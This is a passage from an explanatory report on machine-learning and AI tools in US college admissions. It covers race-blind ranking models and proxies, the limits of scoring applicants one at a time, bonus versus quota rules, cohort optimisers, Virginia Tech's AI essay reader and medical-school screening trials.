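| Direct preference by race | 3.7% | 15.1% | 2003 |
| Preference for characteristics that predict being Black | 3.7% | 25.6% | 1867 |

The indirect route lowered the average SAT by 144 points, and the direct one by 8. Zitzewitz puts the ratio at about 16. It falls to between 6 and 9 in versions that drop UCLA's preference for disadvantaged applicants or account for which applicants would accept an offer. The indirect policy also admits far more Hispanic students, so part of the drop in test scores comes from increasing another kind of diversity.

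The applicant data show why the indirect route is inefficient. Black students made up 6.0% of UCLA applicants from families earning under $40,000 and 2.8% of those from families with $100,000 or more (or with no income on file). A preference for low-income applicants therefore helps Black applicants more than others, but 94% of the people it helps are not Black. Among applicants with SAT mathematics scores from 700 to 720, family income barely predicts whether a student is Black, since Black students were about 1% of every income band. Income predicts whether an applicant is Hispanic much better overall, but hardly at all at those scores. A selective college that looks for high-scoring, low-income applicants will mostly find white and Asian ones.

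Class-based preferences help poor students, but other research also indicates that they are a weak tool for restoring racial diversity. *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit* (Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria, 2025) cites an estimate that URM students made up only about one in six high-achieving, low-income students in 1992. It also cites an estimate that the 153 most selective colleges would have to spend an additional $8 billion a year on financial aid, an 80% increase, to maintain their diversity through preferences for Pell Grant recipients.

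### From simulations to enrolment

Lee, Harvey and colleagues and Zitzewitz each studied one university. Sirolly and colleagues modelled admissions at about 800 colleges, using data from more than 535,000 applicants who reported their records and results to an online service between 2012 and 2020. They estimated how much each tier of colleges valued grades, scores, class rank and race, and then recalculated everyone's chances as if all applicants were white. At the 34 most selective colleges, which enrol about 3% of students, the Black share of admitted students fell by 38% and the Hispanic share by 27%. The average SAT score rose by 10 points. In the next tier, those shares fell by 25% and 13%. At colleges that enrol more than three-quarters of students, almost nothing changed.

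Applicants who did well were more likely to report their results, so the top tier's admission rate was 23% in these data and 13% in official figures. The model had no information on family income, so some of what it attributes to race may be a preference for poorer applicants, which colleges can keep. Sirolly and colleagues also assume that colleges change nothing else, and they decline to call the results a forecast. Still, their method and data differed from those of Lee, Harvey and colleagues, and both studies found a large loss of diversity and a gain of about 10 SAT points.

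Three classes have now entered since the ruling. The Associated Press's *Black enrollment is waning at many elite colleges after affirmative action ban* (Binkley, 2025) reported that Black students made up a smaller share of new students in 2025 than in 2023 at almost all of 20 selective colleges. Bloomberg's *College Diversity Drops Again as Trump Ramps Up Scrutiny* (2026) found the same at 25 of 27 elite colleges, and a smaller Hispanic share at 21.

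The 2026 figures are more mixed. The table combines figures from *Black Enrollment Falls for Third Straight Year* (Muir, 2026), a report by Harvard's student newspaper, and *Black Freshman Enrollment Falls at Harvard and Yale* (Cane, 2026). The remaining numbers come from *Recent Declines in Black First-Year Enrollments at Highly Selective Colleges and Universities* and *Black First-Year Enrollment Is Down at Duke University* (2026), both from The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education.

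| Black share of first-year students | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 18% | 14% | 11.5% | 9.3% |
| Yale | – | 14% | 12% | 10% |
| Princeton | 9% | – | 5% | 8.4% or 8.9% |
| Columbia | 20% | – | 13% | 13% |
| Duke | – | – | 7% | 5% |

*Black and Hispanic enrollment continues to fall at Johns Hopkins University* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that both groups' shares fell again in 2026. Princeton recovered nearly all of its earlier loss in one year, and the two reports of its 2026 share differ slightly.

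The Black share of students at Harvard has fallen by almost half. This is a smaller fall than expected from an estimate cited by Sirolly and colleagues, which used the trial records and found that removing racial preferences would cut the Black share of admitted students by 72%. Harvard's figures are hard to compare because, Muir reports, the college now calculates shares only among students who state their race, and 9% of this year's class did not. Harvard also brought back its test requirement for the class that entered in 2025, so the end of racial preferences was not the only change. It has widened its financial aid and recruited more in rural areas, yet the share of first-generation students fell from 20% to 17% in 2026, and the share with Pell Grants stayed at 21%.

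Most students rejected by the most selective colleges enrolled elsewhere. *Colleges See Major Racial Shifts in Student Enrollment* (2026) describes an analysis by the non-profit Class Action, which found that URM first-year enrolment rose by 8% at flagships, the leading public universities in each state. The College Fix's *Black enrollment shifts, not shrinks, after affirmative action ban* quotes the same analysis's statement that rejected students "were not going to opt out of higher education altogether". This is roughly what Sirolly and colleagues' model predicts, with large losses in the top tier and little change below. Enrolment counts can't show whether the move harms the students.

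None of these figures isolates the effect of a ranking model. Colleges that read every file without a model also lost Black students, because the ruling binds human readers too. Lee, Harvey and colleagues add that an office using a model would have received a much less diverse reading list as soon as it removed race from the model, before any officer had opened a file.

### What a model may use

The law is clearest about direct inputs. Lee, Harvey and colleagues identify 12 that must be removed, covering race, ethnicity and underrepresented minority status. Family income, parents' education and type of school can stay. Stu Schmill, the dean of admissions at MIT, said in 2024 that MIT still considers economic, geographic and educational background, "just not race". A college may therefore train a race-blind model that gives extra weight to first-generation applicants.

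Essays are harder to handle, because a word-count model can't separate an applicant's race from the courage or determination that a university may still reward. If it learned from past decisions to associate the word "Latina" with admission, it would add the same amount to the score of every applicant who used the word, whatever she had done. An admissions office would struggle to defend that weight. A large language model that scores essays for perseverance comes closer to what the ruling allows, provided someone checks whether its scores change when only the applicant's race does.

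The label a model is trained to predict may also be a legal problem. Before the ruling, officers could weigh race, so a model trained on their decisions from that time could carry the old preference forward even with no race input. Lee, Harvey and colleagues think this could arguably breach the ruling. They tried training on "admitted or waitlisted" instead, which race had affected less, but removing race still lowered the top pool's URM share. Colleges could now train a model only on the three seasons of decisions made under the new rules. It would have fewer examples, but it would avoid learning from decisions that a court might call unlawful.

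The main dispute is over proxies. Zitzewitz considers how a court might detect a hidden preference by checking whether race still explains admission decisions after accounting for applicants' lawful characteristics, such as grades, scores and family income. If race must explain nothing, the number of underrepresented minority (URM) students a college admits has to equal the sum of the admitted students' probabilities of being URM, given those characteristics. For example, a college admitting 1,000 students with an average probability of 3% can admit 30 URM students, and to admit 60 it would have to change whom it admits until the average is 6%. If mathematics scores were the only lawful characteristic, a UCLA class that was 3.7% Black would need an average score of about 605, compared with the actual 2004–06 average of 678.

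Much depends on which characteristics the court accepts. Zitzewitz expects judges to refuse those that track race too closely, such as postcode. A model with no race input could then still fail the test, because a preference for certain postcodes would look like a preference for race in the comparison. The same could happen to a college that lawfully rewards what applicants write about discrimination, since essays are not in the court's list of characteristics either. Supporters of such inputs say that a neighbourhood's poverty matters whatever the race of its residents. Critics answer that a college which picked the input because it raises URM numbers is still using race. UCLA would have had trouble answering that criticism, because its acting head had urged the faculty to adopt holistic review quickly while describing the outcry over how few Black freshmen UCLA had.

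Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a model makes such disputes easier to settle than human judgment does. A court can demand its inputs, label and training data, and an expert can rerun it with one characteristic changed, which nobody can do with an admissions officer. Whether this helps an admissions office or puts it at risk depends on whether the office has kept clean records. The federal government already wants the data, and in February 2026 it sued Harvard, which had refused to hand over records on individual applicants. According to Muir, the suit does not allege discrimination by the university.

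## Why ranking applicants is not the same as choosing a class

A model that predicts admission calculates each applicant's probability from that applicant's file alone. But a college has a fixed number of seats, so an applicant who would be admitted from one pool may be rejected from a stronger one. Colleges also want a mix of people, and Harvard considered the whole class when it made its final cuts, known as the "lop".

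Dong and colleagues worked out which admission decisions can be reproduced by scoring each applicant separately. They treat an admissions process as a choice function, a rule that picks the admitted students from any given pool, and study what happens when one more person applies.

### What one new applicant can change

Instability is the largest number of existing applicants whose decisions can change when one new applicant is added. Variability applies to rules under which a new applicant changes at most one of these decisions. It is the number of admitted applicants who could lose their seat, depending on who the new applicant is.

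A college that fills its seats in order of grade average has a value of 1 on both measures. Any strong newcomer displaces the same person, the admitted applicant with the lowest average.

That changes when a school fills different seats by different criteria. Suppose a school has two seats and gives one to the applicant with the best English score and the other to the best mathematician among the rest.

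| Applicant | English | Maths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 90 | 60 | English seat |
| Dan | 70 | 85 | Maths seat |
| Eve | 82 | 78 | No seat, despite the highest total |

If Farid applies, with 95 in English and 50 in maths, he takes the English seat and Carla loses hers. If Grace applies instead, with 50 in English and 95 in maths, Dan loses his. Only one existing decision changes each time, so instability is still 1, but variability is 2.

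The school chooses Dan over Carla when Farid applies, but Carla over Dan when Grace applies. A model that gives each applicant a fixed score ranks Dan and Carla the same way in both pools, so it will be wrong in one of them, however much training data it had.

Admissions decisions become less stable when applicants complement each other. Dong and colleagues use the example of a music director who wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists and gives any remaining places to bassists. If there are six places and the applicants include two cellists, three violinists and several bassists, the director takes both cellists, two violinists and two bassists. If a third cellist then applies, the director takes three cellists and three violinists instead. One violinist gains a place and two bassists lose theirs, so one new applicant has changed three existing decisions. One cellist could change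 five if the director wanted trios of violin, viola and cello, or seven if the director wanted quartets.

An additional applicant can change whom a college admits, even if that applicant is rejected. For example, a college might admit a student for an unusual interest, but if a second applicant had the same interest, it might find neither distinctive and give the place to someone else.

### What a score can and cannot reproduce

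The simplest way to use a prediction model is to admit everyone whose predicted probability is above a fixed cut-off, such as 50%. Each decision then depends only on the applicant's own file, so instability is 0. Dong and colleagues prove that no rule with limited seats can work this way. A college that fills 100 seats would admit everyone in any pool of exactly 100. If its decisions never depended on the other applicants, it would have to admit all 200 when two such pools applied together, even though it has only 100 seats.

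An admissions office can do better by ranking applicants by score and admitting from the top until the seats run out. This reproduces the college's choices in every pool only if the college itself works down one fixed order of all possible applicants. A college that fills its seats from several ordered lists in turn has a variability of at most the number of lists. If its variability is more than 1, no ranking by individual scores can match its choices in every pool.

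The proof is about whether a ranking can exactly reproduce a college's choices in every possible pool, so a ranking may still come close in the pools a college actually gets. The proof also covers only models that score each applicant separately. A program that received the whole pool as input could in principle learn a rule for choosing a set.

Individual scores can also be good enough for some group goals. *Team Performance with Test Scores* (Kleinberg and Raghu, 2015) studies teams whose score is their best member's result. Suppose one type of candidate always produces an idea worth 6, and another produces one worth 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The steady type has the higher average, but two steady people give a team score of 6, while two erratic people average 7.5 because at least one of them succeeds three times in four. The best pair is one of each, which averages 8. A test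 that measures potential instead of average performance would pick the two erratic people, who do nearly as well as the best pair. Kleinberg and Raghu prove that such tests exist for goals of this kind, and that for some other goals no test of individuals comes close to picking the best team.

### The test on New York high schools

New York City's high schools allow a cleaner test than colleges do, because most of their programmes publish their admission rules. Dong and colleagues used records of 58,500 students from 2021 and 57,331 from 2022, and studied 199 programmes that admitted some applicants and rejected others in both years.

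| How the programme fills its seats | Programmes | Ordered lists (equal to variability) |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, by grades, neighbourhood or lottery number | 75 | 1 |
| The same, with a second list that favours students in the city's diversity scheme | 20 | 2 |
| Separate lists for students with low, middle and high grades | 99 | 3 |
| Separate grade lists combined with the diversity scheme | 5 | 6 |

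All of these rules have an instability of 1. For comparison, the researchers invented two rules with no seat limit, and one that pairs high-scoring students with low-scoring ones and has an instability of 5.

The researchers adapted an existing simulator to apply the 2022 rules. Its decisions matched 98.8% of the real ones in 2022 and 91.5% in 2021, when some programmes had used different rules. They used simulated decisions for both years so that only the applicants changed. They also applied each kind of rule to every programme's applicants, which kept differences between programmes from distorting the comparison.

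For each programme and rule, they trained a logistic regression on the 2021 applicants, using only the inputs that mattered, and filled the seats in order of score. They then replaced the 2021 applicants with 2022 ones, a tenth at a time. As the pool changed, accuracy stayed about the same with no seat limit but fell with the real rules, and it fell faster with the pairing rule. Among the real rules, accuracy barely changed for those with one list and dropped further for those with more, although the difference between three lists and six was small.

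Accuracy also fell on the 2021 applicants who remained in the pool, even though the model had trained on them. Their files were the same, but some of the correct answers had changed because these applicants had new rivals.

Fixed cut-offs did even worse. By 2022 more than half of the city's students were in the top grade band, and models that used the previous year's cut-off failed badly at programmes that select on grades. An admissions office could make the same mistake by reusing last year's probability threshold when grades or applications have risen.

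Dong and colleagues studied schools with written rules and did not test holistic college admissions, so extending their findings to holistic admissions is an inference. It is plausible because committees do balance majors, regions and talents. But missing recommendation letters and disagreement among readers also cause errors in models of holistic decisions, and either could cause more error than a change in the applicant pool.

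New York avoids the problem in the advice it gives to families. Its tool shows a student whether their chance at each programme is low, medium or high by simulating the published admissions rules on different applicant pools. A college that reads applications holistically could not do this, because it has no written rule to simulate.

The difference between ranking applicants and choosing a class matters less if a model only decides which files people read first, because the committee can still build the class. But a single list can rank every cellist so low that their files get little careful reading. An office could reduce that risk by ranking applicants separately within each intended major or region and reading from the top of each list.

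### Reserved seats and bonus points

Reserving seats is the oldest way of choosing a class by rule, and both New York's diversity scheme and India's Institutes of Technology use it. The usual alternative is to add points to the scores of applicants from a disadvantaged group. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues, 2020) compares the two for admission to a sought-after engineering degree in Chile, where the university ranks applicants by a weighted sum of school grades and national test scores. Its data are the scores of about 3,500 applicants from 2017 and the first-year grades of about 3,000 students admitted between 2010 and 2014.

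For every bonus added to one group's scores, there is a quota that selects exactly the same people. Suppose a degree has four seats, and private-school applicants score 750, 740, 730 and 720 while public-school applicants score 725, 715 and 700. Reserving two seats for public-school applicants admits the applicants who scored 750, 740, 725 and 715. Adding 20 points to every public-school score admits the same four.

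The quota and the bonus admit different applicants when the pool changes. If a private-school applicant with a score of 760 joins, the quota drops the private-school applicant with 740. The bonus drops the public-school applicant with 715, whose adjusted score of 735 is now fifth. The bonus still ranks applicants in one fixed order, so it has a variability of 1 in Dong and colleagues' terms, while the quota has a variability of 2. A ranking model can therefore apply a bonus from one year to the next, but not a quota.

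In the Chilean data, a bonus of 30 points for applicants with below-median incomes, or 35 for those from public schools, almost closed the corresponding gap in admission rates, with little loss in predicted first-year grades. For scale, the last person admitted scored roughly 722 to 733, and the best applicant about 833. The gap between men and women was smaller, and a bonus of 9.4 points was enough. Changing only the weights on grades and tests, without considering applicants' backgrounds, gave a worse trade-off between predicted grades and the gaps by income and school type. UCLA had a similar experience with indirect preferences.

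The predicted grades deserve some caution. Nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done, so Mathioudakis and colleagues estimated their grades by extending a straight line fitted to data on admitted students. They assumed that equal scores predict equal grades whatever an applicant's background, an assumption that failed for Black and white students in the American survey data. For simplicity, they also treated each decision as independent, which they concede is wrong where seats are limited.

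### Optimising over the whole class

Other methods define a good class with a formula and use a program to search for one. *The Diverse Cohort Selection Problem* (Schumann, Counts and colleagues, 2017) divides applicants into groups and scores a class by adding up the merit scores of the people chosen from each group, taking the square root of each total and adding the roots together. Because a square root grows more slowly as the total rises, the tenth person chosen from a group adds less than the first if their merit scores are equal.

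In one example, three applicants compete for two seats. The first two, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, belong to one group, and the third, with 0.3, belongs to another. If the value of a class is the sum of its members' scores, the first two applicants win, with 1.1 against 0.9 for the first and third. If it is the sum of the square roots of each group's total score, the first and third win, with √0.6 + √0.3, or 1.32, against √1.1, or 1.05. The square-root rule's preference for including both groups is very strong in so small a class. The third applicant would still be chosen over the second with a score of 0.08.

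Schumann and colleagues simulated choosing a class from about 1,600 applications to a large American graduate programme in computer science. When the simulation balanced regions of origin, the class had a diversity score of 22.1, against 20.5 for the committee's actual choices. They describe the loss of merit as small, but they report the square root of total merit, which fell from 8.6 to 8.0. Total merit itself fell from about 74 to about 64, or 13%. Balancing men and women reduced merit by only about 2%, but it also raised the diversity score less, from 11.8 to 12.1.

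These merit scores came from a model trained on earlier years' files, and Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe an applicant's true merit. An optimiser depends on the scores more than a ranking does because it adds them up. If the model squeezed the scores towards the middle, the optimiser would pick different applicants.

*Entrofy Your Cohort* (Huppenkothen, McFee and Norén, 2019) describes a process that separates judging merit from choosing a group. People first decide, without seeing names or institutions, who is good enough. A program called Entrofy then selects a group from those who passed, aiming to match the organisers' target share for each category. At each step it adds the person who does most to close the remaining gaps, giving more credit for filling categories far from their targets. No known method finds the best group quickly for every pool, so the organisers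 run the program about ten times and keep the best result.

Entrofy chose most of the participants for Astro Hack Week, an astronomy workshop, in 2016 and 2017. The 2016 targets covered race, gender, seniority and technical skills. The selected group's shares differed from the targets by an average of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for the whole applicant pool. In 2017, selection reduced the average difference only from 14.8 points to 10, because too few people in some of the target categories had applied. The merit stage removed almost nobody in either year, so the workshop doesn't show how the method would work where selection is mostly about merit. Meeting separate targets for gender and seniority can also leave a group whose senior people are all men, unless the organisers set a target for the combination.

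Bandi and Bertsimas (2021), in *The Price of Diversity*, change the training data. Among the 20,738 American law students they studied, the bar exam pass rate was 30 percentage points lower for Black students than for white students. Their method changes some students' labels from pass to fail and the same number from fail to pass, until the two groups' labelled pass rates nearly match. It chooses these changes while fitting a model to the new labels, and keeps the average grades and test scores of students labelled as passing close to the original.

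With a logistic regression, the average law-school admission test score of those labelled as passing fell by 0.013 standard deviations and their undergraduate grades by 0.005, while their law-school grades rose slightly. Bandi and Bertsimas conclude that the price of diversity is low. But an average over everyone labelled as passing hides the change among the people whose labels changed. Among Black students labelled as passing, the average test score fell from 30.9 to 30.3. A bar exam is also a poor substitute for admissions, because it has no fixed number of places and the label records how each student did on a test. The program sets its conditions for the group as a whole, but it still produces a model that scores people one at a time, with the limits that Dong and colleagues describe.

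A further problem with all of these methods is that a college chooses whom to admit but not who enrols. About 95% of admitted applicants enrol at the Chilean school, but most American colleges have to guess who will accept, so an optimiser that balanced the admitted group could still produce an unbalanced class.

### Which methods American law excludes

An American college may apply any of these methods to groups defined by family income or type of school, but the law bars almost all of them for racial groups. The Supreme Court ruled out reserved seats in *Bakke* and fixed bonus points in *Gratz*, two methods that the Chilean proof shows can select the same people. Since 2023 a college also can't give an optimiser racial targets, as the organisers of Astro Hack Week did, or use Bandi and Bertsimas's method, which adjusts labels by race and rescales grades and test scores separately within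 each racial group.

The law is still uncertain on rules that never mention race but that a college has tuned to change the racial makeup of its class. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. According to Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, a group of parents argues that the district designed its policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans. A court had dismissed the suit because Asian American pupils were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether parents must show that kind of disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. They had declined to hear two similar cases since 2023, according to Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split*.

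The case concerns public schools for younger pupils, but the answer will probably matter to any college that reserves places by income or neighbourhood. Optimisation would make a college's intentions easier to prove, because a program needs explicit targets and a court could ask to see every version the college tried. A committee's reasons for preferring one mix of students can stay vague.

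## How human readers and machine scores work together

Most colleges that use AI in admissions say that people still make every decision. Gecker's *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (2025) reported this from colleges whose software reads transcripts or scores essays. Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reported that admissions departments across the country were turning to such tools to save staff time. Even when people make every decision, the software can have a good deal of influence, depending on the job an office gives it.

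| Use | What people still do | What the software can change |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical help, such as copying transcripts | Judge every file | The facts in front of the reader |
| Ordering the queue | Read every file | Who gets read while seats remain |
| Second score | Score every essay and settle large disagreements | Which essays get another reading, and perhaps the final score |
| Check on outliers | Decide first, then reread the files the software flags | Whose decision gets another look |
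| First cut | Read the files that pass | Whether anyone reads a file at all |

### Clerical help, interviews and reading order

In autumn 2025 Georgia Tech began using software to read transfer students' college transcripts, which staff had been typing into a database course by course. Richard Clark, who runs enrolment there, told Gecker that he expects fewer delays and errors. The university hopes to extend the tool to high-school transcripts, which will be harder to copy correctly because high schools use so many grading scales. Copying is the easiest job to check because the original is in the file, but an error still does harm if the reader relies on the database without checking the original.

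Stony Brook University in New York also uses AI on transcripts. It was testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters that would point out things an officer should consider, such as an illness or a death in the family. Summarizing takes more judgment than copying, because the program has to choose which facts to keep. In the earlier invented example, Ana's advantage over Ben depended on one sentence about the rent in her counsellor's letter. A summary that kept the sentence would help her with a reader who has ten minutes for the file, while one that dropped it would make her look like Ben. An office could measure the effect by giving officers the same old files with and without summaries, much as Bastedo and colleagues tested the College Board's dashboard.

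Other tools are used to find students rather than evaluate them. Georgia Tech was testing one to find low-income students who qualify for Pell Grants and may not know it. This use has the most direct chance of helping poorer students, and a wrong guess does little harm. Virginia State University, a historically Black university, uses AI to get through applications faster and to identify students who open emails or ask questions. It enrolled more than 1,700 first-year students in 2026, about 500 more than the year before, according to All Virginia News' *Virginia State University reports historic fall enrollment* (2026). The university credits the software with part of that growth. But it also started sending current students out with its recruiters, and a historian there thinks the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling has steered Black students away from mostly white colleges, so it is unclear how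 much of the growth came from the AI.

The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) uses a chatbot to collect new evidence. The chatbot interviews applicants on video about research projects they submit, and faculty review the recordings. Ashley Pallie, the admissions director, called the interview "a gauge of authenticity". The interview applies the University of Pennsylvania's advice that applicants should be able to explain how they arrived at what they wrote. Faculty can only judge answers to the questions the chatbot asked, and some applicants will be more at ease on camera than others. Still, the interview is one of the few responses to AI-written applications that doesn't depend on AI detectors.

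Lee, Harvey and colleagues found a model already setting the reading order at one university. When software orders the queue, its influence depends mostly on when the class fills up. A ranked queue may also affect the ratings. Radbruch and Schiprowski's interviewers judged each candidate against the one before. In a ranked queue, the previous file is about equally strong, so strong applicants would no longer benefit from sometimes following weak ones. If readers behave like those interviewers, strong applicants would get slightly lower ratings than in a random order, and weak ones slightly higher. An office could reduce this effect by shuffling the files within each band of the ranking.

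### Virginia Tech's second reader

Virginia Tech has given the fullest public account of pairing human and machine scores. Its applicants answer four questions in up to 120 words each, in a section called the *Ut Prosim Profile*. Until 2025, two people scored each answer on a 12-point scale, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points. Since the 2025–26 season, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs*, one person and one AI model have scored each answer, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points.

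Virginia Tech changed its method because it had received a record 57,622 first-year applications for about 7,000 seats, and even with 200 essay readers it was notifying applicants later every year. It spent three years developing and testing the AI reader with its own researchers, led by Louis Hickman, a psychologist who also co-wrote the 2023 study in which Lira and colleagues trained models to find personal qualities in short essays. The AI reader is a large language model trained on past essays and the scoring rubric. Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrolment, has also described it as a vote among three language models, with the majority deciding the score.

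How often a second person reads an essay depends on how far apart the human and machine scores usually are. Suppose, as an invented example, that the gap between them averages zero and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. About 18% of essays would then have a gap of more than two points, or 1.33 standard deviations, and get an extra reading. If an applicant submits four essays and their gaps are independent, the chance that none gets an extra reading is 0.82⁴, or about 45%. About 55% of files would therefore have at least one essay that gets an extra reading.

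If scores are whole numbers, "more than two" means three or more, and the figures fall to about 10% of essays and 33% of files. The figures also depend on the four gaps being independent. If one strict reader scores all four answers, the gaps will be correlated and the extra readings will be concentrated in fewer files. With the same spread and whole-number scores, the old threshold would have sent only about 0.3% of essays to a third reader, so the tighter threshold makes a substantial difference.

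The extra readings reduce the time saved, though not by much. Espinoza told Gecker that a person takes about two minutes per essay, that the AI can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour, and that the university would save at least 8,000 hours. Four essays from each of 57,622 applicants come to about 230,000, so dropping one human reading of each saves roughly 7,700 hours. In the invented example, extra readings would use between 700 and 1,400 of those hours, leaving more than 6,000.

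Virginia Tech expected the tool to let it announce decisions in late January, a month sooner than usual. *Admissions in the Age of AI* (Espinoza and Pacheco, 2026) presented the system to other admissions offices as a case study in consistency and fairness. In October 2026, Virginia Tech reported that it had met its goals for the new class, with 7,495 first-year students from a record 58,052 applications. The office coped with the volume, but these numbers don't measure the quality of the scores, and the university's admissions news up to that month lists no evaluation of the AI reader. The most useful figures would be how often the person and the model disagreed, which score the second person agreed with, and whether either figure differed between groups of applicants.

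### Errors that both scorers share

Agreement between two scorers is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. Each score can be split into parts:

human score = true quality + shared error + reader's own error

AI score = true quality + shared error + model's own error

gap = reader's own error − model's own error

The gap between a reader's score and a model's score is unaffected by the answer's true quality or by any error the two share. Suppose an answer about looking after younger siblings deserves a 10, but readers have long given such answers about three points less than equally good answers about founding a club. The reader gives it a 7, and the model, trained on years of such scores, also gives it a 7. The gap is zero, so nobody reads the answer again. Every answer of that kind could be scored three points too low without prompting an extra reading.

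Two human readers can also share a prejudice, so the old system had this weakness. But one strict reader out of 200 marks down only the essays that reader scores, and an applicant's other essays may go to someone more lenient, while a quirk in the model affects all 230,000 essays. A majority vote among three models removes some random error, but Corsi and colleagues found that leading models often err in the same direction, so the majority can easily be wrong.

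The study also found that the models squeezed marks towards the middle, which could lead the university to recheck correct scores and accept wrong ones. Suppose an AI reader shrank each score's distance from an average of 7 out of 12 to three-tenths of its size, roughly as those models did. An answer that deserves a 12 would then get 8.5. A reader who rightly gave it 12 would trigger an extra reading, while a reader who missed its quality and gave it 8 would not. The extra reading would waste two minutes, but the missed error would lose the applicant four points without anyone noticing. Virginia Tech's model probably squeezes scores less, because it was trained on scored essays and the models in the study were given no marked examples. The university could check by comparing the spread of the model's scores with the spread of its readers' scores.

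When the human and AI scores are close, the AI score's influence also depends on how the office uses it. If the human score stands, the AI score only determines which essays get another reading, and one person judges each unflagged essay instead of the previous two. The Dutch ratings of personal statements showed that one reader's score is much less reliable than the average of two. If the office averages the human and AI scores, reliability improves, but any bias in the AI scores affects the result.

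Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared large language models with an older type of essay-scoring program. Both gave English learners scores that differed from human ones, though the language models' gaps were subtler. Suppose a model marks one group's essays a point lower than readers do, on average, with the same spread as before and whole-number scores. About 17% of that group's essays would then get an extra reading, compared with 10% of everyone else's. The extra readings protect those applicants, but the other 83% of the group's essays get no extra reading, and each loses about 0.3 of a point if the office averages the scores.

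To find errors that the human reader and the machine share, an admissions office has to check essays on which their scores agree. It could send a random sample of these essays to senior readers who haven't seen either score, or change only the signs of the writer's background in some essays and score them again.

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill has disclosed less about how it uses machine scores. In January 2025 its student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, reported that the university was using AI to evaluate the grammar and writing style of applicants' essays, and applicants, parents and students objected. The university now says on its website that AI programs "provide data points" about essays and transcripts, and that trained people evaluate every application. If a score comes with no rule for using it, each reader has to decide how much it should count, and no threshold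 prompts a second look when the reader disagrees with it. Grammar is also a poor measure at the moment, because it is among the things that chatbots have improved most in applicants' essays.

### Medical schools and the first cut

Medical schools and hospitals have also tested software for the initial screening of applications. New York University's medical school ran a randomised trial of it in a real admissions season. In *Artificial Intelligence Screening of Medical School Applications*, Triola, Reinstein and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 14,555 applications from 2013 to 2017 that faculty had marked as invite for interview, hold for review, or reject. On applications from the 2018 season, the model had an AUC of 0.83 for identifying invited applicants, 0.82 for rejected applicants, and only 0.62 for the "hold" group. The lower figure is to be expected if faculty put the files they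 found hard to judge in that group.

For the 2019 season, the school randomly assigned 1,827 applications to faculty screeners and 1,873 to the model. Faculty and the model recommended similar shares of applicants for interview, both overall and among women and applicants from groups underrepresented in medicine. The admissions committee followed nearly all the recommendations. Among applicants from underrepresented groups, it offered interviews to 70 of the 71 whom faculty recommended and 61 of the 65 whom the model recommended, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

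This is strong evidence that a model can take over a screening step without changing the totals, and better evidence than any selective undergraduate college has produced for such a tool. But two screeners can recommend the same number of people and choose different ones, and equal rates for two groups don't show whether the model found the same applicants within each. The comparison covers only the model's choices and the faculty's usual ones, so it can't show whether either chose the better future doctors. The model was also trained on decisions from years when American medical schools could still take race into account, so the diversity of its choices in 2019 doesn't show what a race-blind version trained on the same files would do.

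Residency programmes, the hospital training that follows medical school, receive thousands of applications and often use examination scores to screen them. Burk-Rafel, Reinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Decision Support Tool for Residency Applicant Screening and Review*, trained a model on 8,243 applications to one internal medicine programme, which had invited 15% of the applicants to interview. The model's AUC was 0.95, and it barely fell when they removed the national licensing examination scores. That is much higher than the AUCs of the undergraduate admission models, perhaps because a single programme screens applicants more consistently.

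The programme also used the tool as a check on outliers, to look for promising applicants whom its usual screen had passed over. This is the safest of these uses for the applicants flagged, because a flag can only get them another reading. It can still hurt others, since interview places are limited and each one that goes to a flagged applicant is one that someone else doesn't get. The Irvine proposal, by contrast, would have sent a file back whenever the model and the readers disagreed, in either direction. A surprisingly high human score would therefore also have led to a second look, even though such scores may be what holistic review exists to produce.

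The first cut is harder to supervise because an office seldom learns about the files it doesn't read. Texas's GRADE system had people briefly check its likely rejects, while Purdue's coordinator spent only seconds on each applicant. To check its cut, an office could read a random sample of the files below the line in full every year and count how many it would have admitted.

### What people do when they see a score

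People who see a machine's score may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring, or they may stop checking it, which is known as automation bias. They may also ignore the score when they shouldn't. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

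Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but adding people tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. In an experiment on sorting pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. People who know the subject are apparently better at judging when to overrule the AI. Combining the two also tended to hurt results when people had to choose between options and improve them when people had to create something.

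An admissions office can't easily tell which of the two cases it is in. The formulas that Kuncel and colleagues studied predicted first-year grades modestly better than people did, so the hotel reviews look like the closer match for that task. People may well be better at judging what a supermarket job meant in one applicant's life. The bird and hotel experiments had right answers to check against, but most of what admissions readers judge has no known right answer.

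Some of the best-known research on distrust of algorithms used admissions files. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how MBA students had done, using data from the students' applications. A statistical model did better than the participants, but those who had watched it make predictions, including errors, were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them. The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its answers, even slightly. An admissions office may therefore get more use out of a score if readers can change it by a point or two than if they must accept or reject it as is.

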